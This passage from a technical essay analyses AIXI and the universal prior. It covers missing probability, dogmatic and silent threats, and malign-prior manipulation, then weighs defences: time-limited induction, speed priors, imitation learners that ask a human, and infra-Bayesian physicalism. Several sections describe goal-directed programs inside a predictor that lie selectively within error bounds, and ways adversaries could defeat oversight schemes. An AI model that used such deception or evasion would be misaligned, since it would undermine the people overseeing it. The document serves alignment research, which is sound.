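The budget assumes a true environment that never ends. Under the death reading, the true environment may itself be dangerous. Ideally AIXI would learn how dangerous it is, but Martin and colleagues prove that it does not. They call an environment safe if no probability is missing after any history, and risky otherwise. Their Theorem 9 states that in a computable safe environment, the missing share after AIXI's own actions tends to zero with probability 1.

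Theorem 10 concerns a risky environment μ and its normalised twin $\mu_{\text{norm}}$, in which the same percepts arrive in the same proportions but the agent never dies. On any history, the weight of μ relative to its twin can only fall or stay the same. The reason is that normalising raises the probability of every percept that does arrive, so with each cycle

$$\frac{w_\mu}{w_{\mu_{\text{norm}}}} \;\text{ is multiplied by }\; 1 - L_\mu$$

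where $L_\mu$ is the true chance of dying in that cycle. If the agent faces a 1% risk each time, 100 cycles reduce the ratio to 37% of its starting value, and 1,000 cycles reduce it to about 0.004%. Only the agent's death could count in favour of μ, and the agent never observes that. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

Theorem 11 gives the conclusion for the whole mixture. If μ is computable and risky, then with μ-probability 1, AIXI's predictions converge to those of the safe twin and the missing share after its own actions tends to zero. The total expected squared error against the twin is at most $K(\mu_{\text{norm}})\ln 2$. When every cycle carries the same risk, however, the agent has no chance of surviving forever. In that case, the result is best understood as describing what AIXI would come to believe along a history on which it kept surviving. The proof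 supports this reading too, because one of its steps averages over the safe twin's histories.

These results are less alarming than they sound. With a fixed risk per cycle, the ratio is multiplied by the agent's chance of having survived that long. An agent that has survived twenty rounds of a 50% risk finds the safe twin about a million times more credible, relative to the truth, than it did at the start, but only about one such agent in a million survives that long. The agent's reasoning is sound given what it can observe.

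The theorems show that as long as the agent keeps taking an action and surviving, it loses confidence in every hypothesis that assigned that action a chance of death, including a correct one. The agent's experience therefore doesn't test whether a warning was honest.

### Actions that nobody tests

Everything so far concerns actions that the agent takes. Martin and colleagues use a cliff to illustrate what happens with an action it never takes. In their environment, one action is always safe and returns the same percept each time, while the other is a jump off a cliff, which always ends the percepts. An agent that never jumps sees an endless run of the safe percept. The environment with the cliff and a version without it predict that run equally well, so their relative weights never change. AIXI therefore becomes sure that it will live forever if it never jumps, but not that it would survive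 a jump.

The example takes for granted that AIXI stays away from the edge, which depends on how strongly it believes in the cliff. The perilous environment makes the condition exact. Suppose an agent assigns probability p to the perilous environment, with its 50% chance of death each time, and 1 − p to its safe twin. Always taking the risky action is worth 2/3 in the first and 2 in the second, against 1 for the safe action. The agent takes the risk when

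$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,p + 2\,(1-p) > 1, \quad\text{that is, when } p < \tfrac{3}{4}$$

A difference of two percentage points in the prior can greatly change what a surviving agent ends up believing. An agent that initially assigns the danger a probability of 76% plays safe, learns nothing about it and still assigns it 76% after a million cycles. An agent that starts at 74% takes the risk, and if it survives ten times, its probability for the danger falls to about 0.3%, whether or not the danger is real.

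An adversarial hypothesis can exploit this. The weight of any hypothesis ν relative to the true environment μ is

$$\frac{w_\nu(h)}{w_\mu(h)} = \frac{w_\nu}{w_\mu}\prod_{t}\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t)}{\mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}\,a_t)}$$

where $a_t$ is the action the agent took at time t and $h_{<t}$ is the history before it. If ν stops after an action that the agent takes, the next percept makes one factor zero, and ν is gone. If ν stops after an action that the agent doesn't take, that prediction never enters the product. More data can eliminate the competitors that predict badly, but a hypothesis that agrees with the truth about everything the agent does keeps its starting ratio to the truth for ever.

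### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter use the dogmatic prior to turn this into a theorem about spoken threats. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the agent has finitely many possible actions and percepts, that one of the percepts carries a reward of 0, and that the discount factors have a finite sum. They show that for any computable policy π, any universal mixture ξ and any ε > 0, there is another universal mixture ξ′ such that the action π recommends is the only optimal one under ξ′ after every history that is consistent with π and leaves π with a value above ε under ξ.

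The proof uses the mixture ξ′ described earlier, which adds a threatening environment ν to ξ and is still universal because it gives every environment some positive weight. Until the agent deviates from π, ν makes the same predictions as ξ, so no data can reduce ν's share of the mixture. Following π is therefore worth the same under ξ′ as under ξ, which is more than ε by assumption. After a deviation, ν contributes no value, and the rest of the mixture has a share of ε/(1 + ε) and can contribute a value of at most 1. Deviating is therefore worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε, so the agent follows π.

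Because there are only finitely many histories up to a given length, one can choose ε small enough to keep the agent following π through all of them, and discounting makes later rewards count for almost nothing. AIXI can then get nearly the same value as π in every environment, however bad π is. If the agent has a finite lifetime, any policy, computable or not, is uniquely optimal for some universal prior. Theorists had conjectured that AIXI would come to act optimally in every computable environment, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites the dogmatic prior as a notable example of why it need not.

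A later proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* spreads the threat over the whole class of environments. It pairs every environment with a copy that behaves identically under π and punishes deviations, then shifts weight from each original to its copy. No individual program needs a large weight, so the proof avoids the objection that no real prior would give half its weight to a single threatening environment.

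The proof still requires the punishing copies to outweigh the originals, but on an ordinary machine they would start with less weight. If adding the threat takes ten bits, the copy has about a thousandth of the original's weight. Data never reduce that ratio, but a threat with so little weight changes the agent's choice only when the obedient policy is already within about 0.1% of the best alternative.

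### Why both kinds of threat last

Under the death reading, the dogmatic threat works equally well if the environment stops after a deviation. This silent version doesn't need a percept with zero reward. If every percept gave a reward of at least 0.5, no hypothesis could predict endless zero rewards, but one could still stop producing percepts.

Spoken and silent threats therefore persist for the same reason. The agent sees only what follows the actions it takes, and both kinds of hypothesis predict those observations as well as the honest hypotheses do. The agent never tests what either kind predicts, or fails to predict, after the action it avoids.

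A comment under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* notes that threats may stay credible for longer than promises, because a threat may have to be carried out only if the user disobeys. A user who obeys finds out whether the promised reward arrives. In the earlier two-action example, with values from 0 to 1, adding a promise to a threat lowered the weight needed from 37.5% to 23.1%, but the first broken promise would eliminate the hypothesis. A hypothesis that makes only threats can influence the same choice repeatedly, though if the user normalises, only a spoken threat can do this.

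The two kinds of threat differ a little once the user disobeys. Any percept refutes a hypothesis that has stopped, while a prediction of zero reward survives until a positive reward arrives. If half of the rewards after the forbidden action are zero anyway, that prediction has a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten cycles, and it gains weight with each zero. Either kind of threat can also postpone its punishment by predicting normally for a thousand cycles after the deviation and only then stopping or predicting zero reward. The user can't refute it until then, but discounting makes a distant punishment matter less, unless the user cares almost as much about the distant future as about the present.

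## Computable approximations and defences against adversarial hypotheses

Nobody can compute the exact prior, so users have to approximate it by leaving out long programs, limiting how long each program runs, or both. These cuts change which hypotheses are considered, and they leave unassigned some probability that the exact prior assigns.

### Programs that haven't finished

A user who runs every program for only a million steps can't tell the programs that have stopped for good from those that are just slow. In the exact prior, only the stopped programs cause missing probability, but in the approximation the slow ones do too.

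For example, suppose programs with 50% of the weight quickly predict a 0, and programs with 20% quickly predict a 1. Programs with another 20% predict a 1 after a billion steps, and the last 10% have stopped permanently. The table shows what the user concludes with a small and a large computing budget.

| Treatment of the missing probability | A million steps | Ten billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Death: chance that the data end | 30% | 10% |
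| Ignorance: range for the chance of a 1 | 20% to 50% | 40% to 50% |
| Normalisation: chance of a 1 | 29% | 44% |

If unassigned probability is read as the chance of death, buying a faster computer cuts that chance from 30% to 10%, although nothing in the world has become safer. This reading also makes actions with complicated consequences look deadlier than simple ones, because programs need longer to work those consequences out. An unfinished computation that will eventually print a symbol already has a definite answer, which the user doesn't know yet.

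That situation is much better described as ignorance. More computing narrows the range, and the new range lies inside the old one as long as the same programs have reproduced the history. If a slow program reproduces the history later, it adds its own weight and can shift the range. The normalised forecast can move in either direction, depending on what the slow programs predict.

In *I "invented" semimeasure theory and all I got was imprecise probability theory*, Wyeth suspects that even this is a poor substitute for logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Such a method could use the structure of a slow program's computation to estimate what the program will print. It could not do this for a program that has really stopped, because there is no next symbol to estimate.

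Deadlines make it easier for an adversary to stay silent. In the exact prior, simulated agents who want to leave a gap have to keep their output channel quiet forever, which took about 16 bits in the example based on Cohen's model. If the user has a time limit, they only have to delay the next symbol until it has passed, though they need to know roughly how long it is. Users who normalise face a further risk, because they rely on enough honest hypotheses still predicting, and a deadline can remove honest hypotheses that are merely slow.

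### Induction with a time limit

*From SLT to AIT*, a post written at the AI company Goodfire, works out what a limited form of induction can guarantee. The inductor gives equal weight to every program of exactly N bits and halts any that exceeds T steps or runs out of memory. Simple programs still get more weight in total, because a program that needs only K bits can be padded to N bits with junk in $2^{N-K}$ ways. Together, these copies hold about $2^{-K}$ of the total weight, as in the exact prior.

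Each program reads an input x and prints the digits of the probability that its label y is 1. If the machine halts a program early, the digits printed so far can serve as a coarser prediction, so an unfinished program needn't leave probability unassigned. The user still needs a rule for programs that have printed no digits. Reading an empty output as zero, for instance, would mean the program rules out the label 1.

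Let P* be any program that fits within the limits, and let K(P*) be its shortest length in bits. The inductor's total error, in bits, then satisfies

$$\sum_i \log_2\frac{1}{p(y_i\mid x_i)} \;\le\; \sum_i \log_2\frac{1}{P^*(y_i\mid x_i)} + K(P^*)$$

where p is the inductor's own probability for each label. If a 300-bit program predicts the data well and runs in time, the inductor never falls more than 300 bits behind it. The guarantee is weaker than Solomonoff's, since the true source of the data may be too slow to include. The post's answer is that fast programs predict many real-world data fairly well, though it admits to not knowing why.

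In the comments on Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, one commenter uses time-limited induction as a working model of advanced AI and considers it well behaved. Another objected that a time limit usually excludes our universe as a hypothesis, because simulating it takes far too much computing. Any program that predicts well within the limit must then be something else, possibly a compact learning program with its own prior and goals. The first commenter doubted that wrapping a predictor inside a general learner would ever be the shortest way to write it. The second replied that a description of a moderately complex world can easily be longer than a description of a program that learns about it.

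When asked how one could know that the inductor has no goals, the first commenter pointed to the error bound. The second commenter offered perhaps $400 for a post explaining how the bound excludes programs with goals, but doubted that it does, because such a program can also predict very well on average and choose when to lie.

The arithmetic supports the second commenter. Suppose the bound allows 300 bits of error, and a program with goals controls the forecast. Each time the program gives the true answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, the error grows by about 10 bits. It can do this about thirty times without exceeding the bound, and once may be enough to achieve its goals. The bound also doesn't cover actions the user never takes, and another commenter noted that it assumes programs only print predictions. On a real computer, a program might interfere with the machine.

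The time limit does exclude an adversarial program that has to run a whole universe before its first prediction, which was nostalgebraist's point about practical predictors. It still allows one that predicts quickly and has its own aims.

*Making Solomonoff Induction Effective or You Can Learn What You Can Bound*, by Zimmermann and Cremers, connects learning to proof instead of using a fixed limit. It shows that a sequence is learnable if a chosen system of axioms can prove that some computable function always gives an answer and grows at least as fast as the running time of the process that generates the sequence. With a proved bound, a user would know when to stop waiting for a program. Programs whose running time the axioms can't bound would remain a problem.

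### Approximations that never agree

Critics complain that the universal prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine and that it can't be computed. Defenders usually reply to the first complaint that different versions of the prior converge as data accumulate, and to the second that it can be approximated. The philosopher Sven Neth argues that these two replies don't work together.

Neth starts from Putnam's construction, which implies that any computable probability distribution gives probability zero to some computable sequence. Two approximations can each give positive probability to a sequence that the other rules out. The standard convergence theorem then doesn't apply, because it requires both distributions to give probability zero to the same events. Nielsen and Stewart proved in 2018 that when one distribution gives positive probability to an event that the other rules out, the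 first also gives positive probability to polarisation, in which shared evidence drives the two towards maximal disagreement.

For example, one user might give probability 1/2 to an endless run of zeros and 1/2 to fair coin flips, while another believes only in fair coin flips. After ten zeros, the first user is 99.9% sure that the zeros will continue forever. The second still gives that outcome probability zero, and no number of further zeros will change this.

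Neth doubts that a physical agent can hold an incomputable prior, so it may be wrong to reply that the approximations are only tools for reporting one that the user holds. If Neth is right, an estimate of how much weight adversarial hypotheses have under one approximation needn't hold under another, however much data both users see.

The time-limited inductor is less exposed than this may suggest. According to *From SLT to AIT*, changing its machine adds only the length of a translation program to the error bound, provided the new machine has enough time and memory. Two such inductors will therefore keep up with any predictor that fits within both sets of limits. They can keep disagreeing only if one can predict the data well and the other can't.

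Neth also assumes that an approximation has no missing probability, because a user whose probabilities don't sum to one can be led to accept bets that guarantee a loss. The argument applies only once the user has assigned any missing probability. Two people who run the same programs for the same time but assign that probability differently have already chosen different approximations.

### Penalising slow programs

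A speed prior reduces a program's weight according to its running time. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, propose the version

$$S(x) = \sum_{p\,\to\,x} \frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)}$$

where the sum runs over the programs that print x and t(p, x) is the number of steps p takes to do so. Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. All the strings that take more than t steps to compute share a total probability of at most 1/t, so a simulated world that runs for 10³⁰ steps before printing the user's data starts with a weight of at most 10⁻³⁰.

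The honest hypothesis pays too, however. Ignoring the division of effort among targets, the agents come out ahead when

$$\ell_A + \log_2 t_A \;<\; \ell_H + \log_2 t_H$$

If the honest program also simulates a universe, and the agents' program takes a million times longer, the penalty for running time reduces the agents' advantage by only 20 bits. In Christiano's invented example that advantage was 400 bits, so their program would have to be about 10¹²⁰ times slower to lose it. The defence works far better if some honest program predicts the data quickly without simulating anything.

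It also makes learning worse. For data from a source that a fast algorithm can approximate, Filan and colleagues prove that the predictor's extra loss is at most

$$2D_n + 2\sqrt{L_n D_n}, \qquad D_n = O(\log n)$$

after n symbols, where $L_n$ is the loss of someone who knows the source. ("Fast" here means in polynomial time, so that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length.) On a fixed sequence that a fast program can generate, this comes to a number of errors that may grow with log n, whereas Solomonoff's predictor makes a bounded number. Computing the prior takes doubly exponential time in general. Jürgen Schmidhuber's original speed prior needs only exponential time, but Filan and colleagues could prove its learning guarantee only for sequences without randomness.

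Filan and colleagues note that their prior is still a semimeasure, and its formula makes it lose probability even when no program ever stops. If a program prints one symbol per step, the formula divides its weight by n after n symbols and by n + 1 after the next, so a share of 1/(n + 1) of the remaining weight is lost. Someone at step 1,000 who believed only this program would give a probability of just 1/2 to the data lasting until step 2,000. Since no program can print n symbols in fewer than n steps, all the strings of length n together have a probability of at most 1/n. On the death reading, a user of this prior would be certain that the data will end, although many of its programs print forever. The loss comes from the formula's penalty for computation time and is not evidence of danger, so normalising seems much more reasonable here.

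Kosoy's argument that the attack doesn't depend on the details of Solomonoff induction also applies to speed priors. A fast hypothesis can reason about what such simulators would want, as Matolcsi's Oracle does, instead of running their universe, so the speed penalty applies only to the reasoning. A program that predicts honestly almost all the time and spends 10% of its computation deciding when to deviate loses only 0.15 bits to the penalty.

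A steeper speed penalty would further reduce the weight of a fast adversarial program, but it would also reduce the weight of benign programs that need long computations to predict well. A prior based only on speed would favour a table that stores the data so far and gives no useful predictions. A speed penalty therefore defends well against slow simulated civilisations but poorly against fast programs with goals.

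### Asking a human when hypotheses disagree

The next defence deliberately leaves some probability unassigned. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes a program that learns to act like a human demonstrator. It keeps a weighted list of models of the demonstrator and, at each step, uses only the leading ones. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the program asks the demonstrator to choose.

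For instance, one leading model might assign probability 70% to the demonstrator going left and 30% to going right, while another assigns 40% and 60%. The program then goes left with probability 40%, goes right with probability 30%, and queries the demonstrator with the remaining 30%. This gap measures disagreement among models that all make complete predictions.

As long as the true model is among the leaders, the program never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. An adversarial model can lower the minimums, which leads to more questions, but it can't raise any of them. It would achieve even less by predicting nothing. Cohen and colleagues consider only models that always predict, but if one of the leaders predicted nothing, every minimum would be zero, so the program would ask the demonstrator, whose answer would eliminate that model.

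A parameter α controls how many models count as leaders. A model qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight w, the chance that it ever drops out is at most α/w. The price is the number of questions. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step t, and there are |A| possible actions, then

$$\mathbf{E}\Bigl[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Bigr] \;\le\; |A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Bigl(\frac{24}{w} + 12\Bigr)$$

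The sum is finite, so questions eventually become rare, but the bound can be very large. Suppose the true model starts with a weight of one in a million and the designers accept a 1% chance of losing it. They then need α = 10⁻⁸, and with two actions the bound is about 5 × 10³¹.

Results in practice can be far better than the bound guarantees. In a toy example, the program imitates a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, using about half a million models and α = 10⁻¹⁴. Over 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps, and no client left. But none of those models was adversarial. The theorems also require the true demonstrator to be among the models the program considers, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often unrealistic.

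A commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the paper, proposed a harder case. Suppose there are N models, all but one of them bad, and N decisions. On one decision, which nobody can identify beforehand, all the bad models output the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a different bad model outputs something other than the correct action. The program can't tell the decisions apart, so it has to make a query every time. The number of queries can grow like one over the weight of the true model, and the commenter thought this weight might be below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴. Cohen thought the case unrealistic, because the first paragraph of data would eliminate most wrong models.

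Another commenter sketched a cheaper rule for yes-or-no predictions. Assume that malign hypotheses start with a total weight of at most ε and the true one with at least δ. The program answers when the surviving hypotheses on one side outweigh the other side by more than ε, or when one side has no hypotheses left. Otherwise it asks. While the surviving weight is large, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one hypothesis of weight δ or more. The total is roughly

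$$\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \frac{\epsilon}{\delta}$$

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.000001, this defence needs about 1,010 questions. But the first commenter gave a significant probability to ε/δ being 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would require at least 10³⁰ questions. The number of questions therefore depends on the same unknown difference in bits that Christiano and his critics disagree about.

Kosoy's dilemma, which she raised against a similar proposal in the comments on Xu's essay, depends on this ratio. If an AI pauses at every small conflict between its hypotheses, it will always be pausing. If it allows some margin, the malign hypotheses win, because she expects them to be astronomically more likely than the truth for an agent with a Cartesian viewpoint. In Cohen and colleagues' scheme, α is the margin. If adversaries are 100 bits ahead, α has to be below about $2^{-100}$ to keep the true model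 among the leaders, and so many models then qualify that the program may hardly ever act alone. A larger α lets the true model drop out, and the program can then act without asking when the adversaries agree with one another.

The dilemma matters only if the adversarial hypotheses are more probable than the true one. Asking a human also assumes that one is available, knows the right answer and has time to give it. One commenter worried that many AI systems might all stop to ask at the same moment, when waiting would be dangerous.

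### Hypotheses about the world instead of the inputs

Kosoy's own remedy, infra-Bayesian physicalism, targets the adversaries' initial advantage. She and Alexander Appel published the theory in 2021, and Filan discussed it with her at length in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. "Infra-Bayesian" refers to reasoning with credal sets and choosing for the worst case. "Physicalism" means that a hypothesis describes the world as a whole and doesn't have to predict the agent's inputs directly.

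With a Cartesian agent, the competing descriptions have roughly these lengths, where P is our physics and P′ is the simulators' physics:

$$\text{honest:}\quad K(P) + K(\text{long bridge rule})$$

$$\text{simulators:}\quad K(P') + K(\text{short bridge rule})$$

Kosoy mentions a hundred bits as a possible saving for the simulators, which would make their hypothesis $2^{100}$ times as likely.

A physicalist agent knows its own source code. To test a hypothesis about the world, it looks for places where the hypothesis implies that code is running and checks whether the inputs there match what the agent has seen. Hypotheses therefore don't need a bridge rule to specify where the agent is, which removes the advantage simulators had from offering a shorter bridge rule than the non-adversarial hypothesis needed.

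The change should also make some accidental threats less likely. Kosoy imagines somebody throwing a towel over an AI's camera. A Cartesian agent could take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever all the pixels go black, since that condition is easy to state in terms of its inputs. The same condition is very complicated to state in a description of the whole world. This reasoning would also count against programs that stop or deviate after a history that is simple only when described from the agent's point of view. After the change, the agent could also represent its own destruction directly, as a world in which its code stops running, instead of inferring it from missing probability.

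Even without the bridge rule, K(P) must still be compared with K(P′). If the simulators' physics is simpler than ours and their world runs the agent's code on the right inputs, the simulation hypothesis could still win. Kosoy hopes that physicalist agents in the same universe would then at least agree. She conjectures a version of Robert Aumann's agreement theorem, which says that people who start from the same prior can't knowingly disagree. A Cartesian AI and its user in effect have different priors, because each reasons from its own viewpoint. The AI can therefore become convinced that it is in a simulation while the user has no reason to think so. If the conjecture holds, manipulators couldn't exploit that difference. At the time of the 2022 interview, her version of the theorem was still unproven and performance guarantees for physicalist agents remained to be worked out. She described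 the general question of efficient algorithms as very much open.

Kosoy also considers whether an agent might learn physicalism without anyone building it in. AIXI can't do so in the obvious way, because the hypothesis would have to contain AIXI's own source code, which is infinitely long. An agent that can experiment on a computer might learn it using a shorter version of its code. But in a comment on Xu's essay, she warned that a physicalist hypothesis inside a Cartesian agent could itself be an agent with different goals, in which case one adversarial hypothesis would have replaced another.

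Changing the prior is a less drastic way to remove the saving. A commenter on Cohen's post proposed drawing the physics from a simplicity prior and the bridge rule from a separate prior that favours rules that are easy to compute, even if they take many bits to describe. An objector worried about giant universes that run every possible computation and leave the bridge rule to pick out the useful one. The reply was that moving a program into the bridge rule would increase the total penalty. The objector still found the approach frightening, because an attacker needs only one remaining flaw in the prior, such as a failure to make the anthropic update.

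### Refusing to respond to threats

Threats work only on agents that give in to them, and the commenter under Wyeth's post who suggested never doing what simulators want also put this in terms of probabilities. Adversaries succeed when, given its observations, the agent is more likely to be in their simulation than in the real world. If they simulate only agents they can influence, an agent that ignores them has zero probability of being in their simulation.

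Zero is too optimistic, because the simulators would have to predict the agent's resolve perfectly. If one civilisation in a thousand misjudges it and runs the simulation anyway, the adversaries lose about 10 bits of weight. That loss would decide a close contest, but it would matter little if the adversaries led by 100 bits.

A more basic difficulty, raised in reply, is that manipulation looks like an ordinary belief. The agent's model starts to predict that most available actions will have terrible results, and the agent would need another belief from the same prior to decide that these predictions are hostile.

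Another comment shows that declining to bargain with other universes isn't enough. Suppose an agent considers only the consequences its actions cause, but concludes that 99.9% of its copies are in simulations that reward obedience. It will obey, because it expects obedience to cause the reward.

A user can refuse to give in to silent threats, without identifying who is behind them, by ignoring any probability that goes missing after an action. This amounts to normalising, so a silent hypothesis counts as though its predictions matched those of the others. But this user also ignores real dangers, such as the one in the perilous environment.

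To refuse a spoken threat, the user must be able to tell it from a warning. A hypothesis that predicts disaster because disaster is coming makes the same forecast as one whose inhabitants want to frighten the user, and no data can distinguish them until the user takes the action. Refusal also can't discourage a threat that nobody is making. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic environment, for example, punishes disobedience but contains no one who could learn that the user has resolved to ignore the threat.
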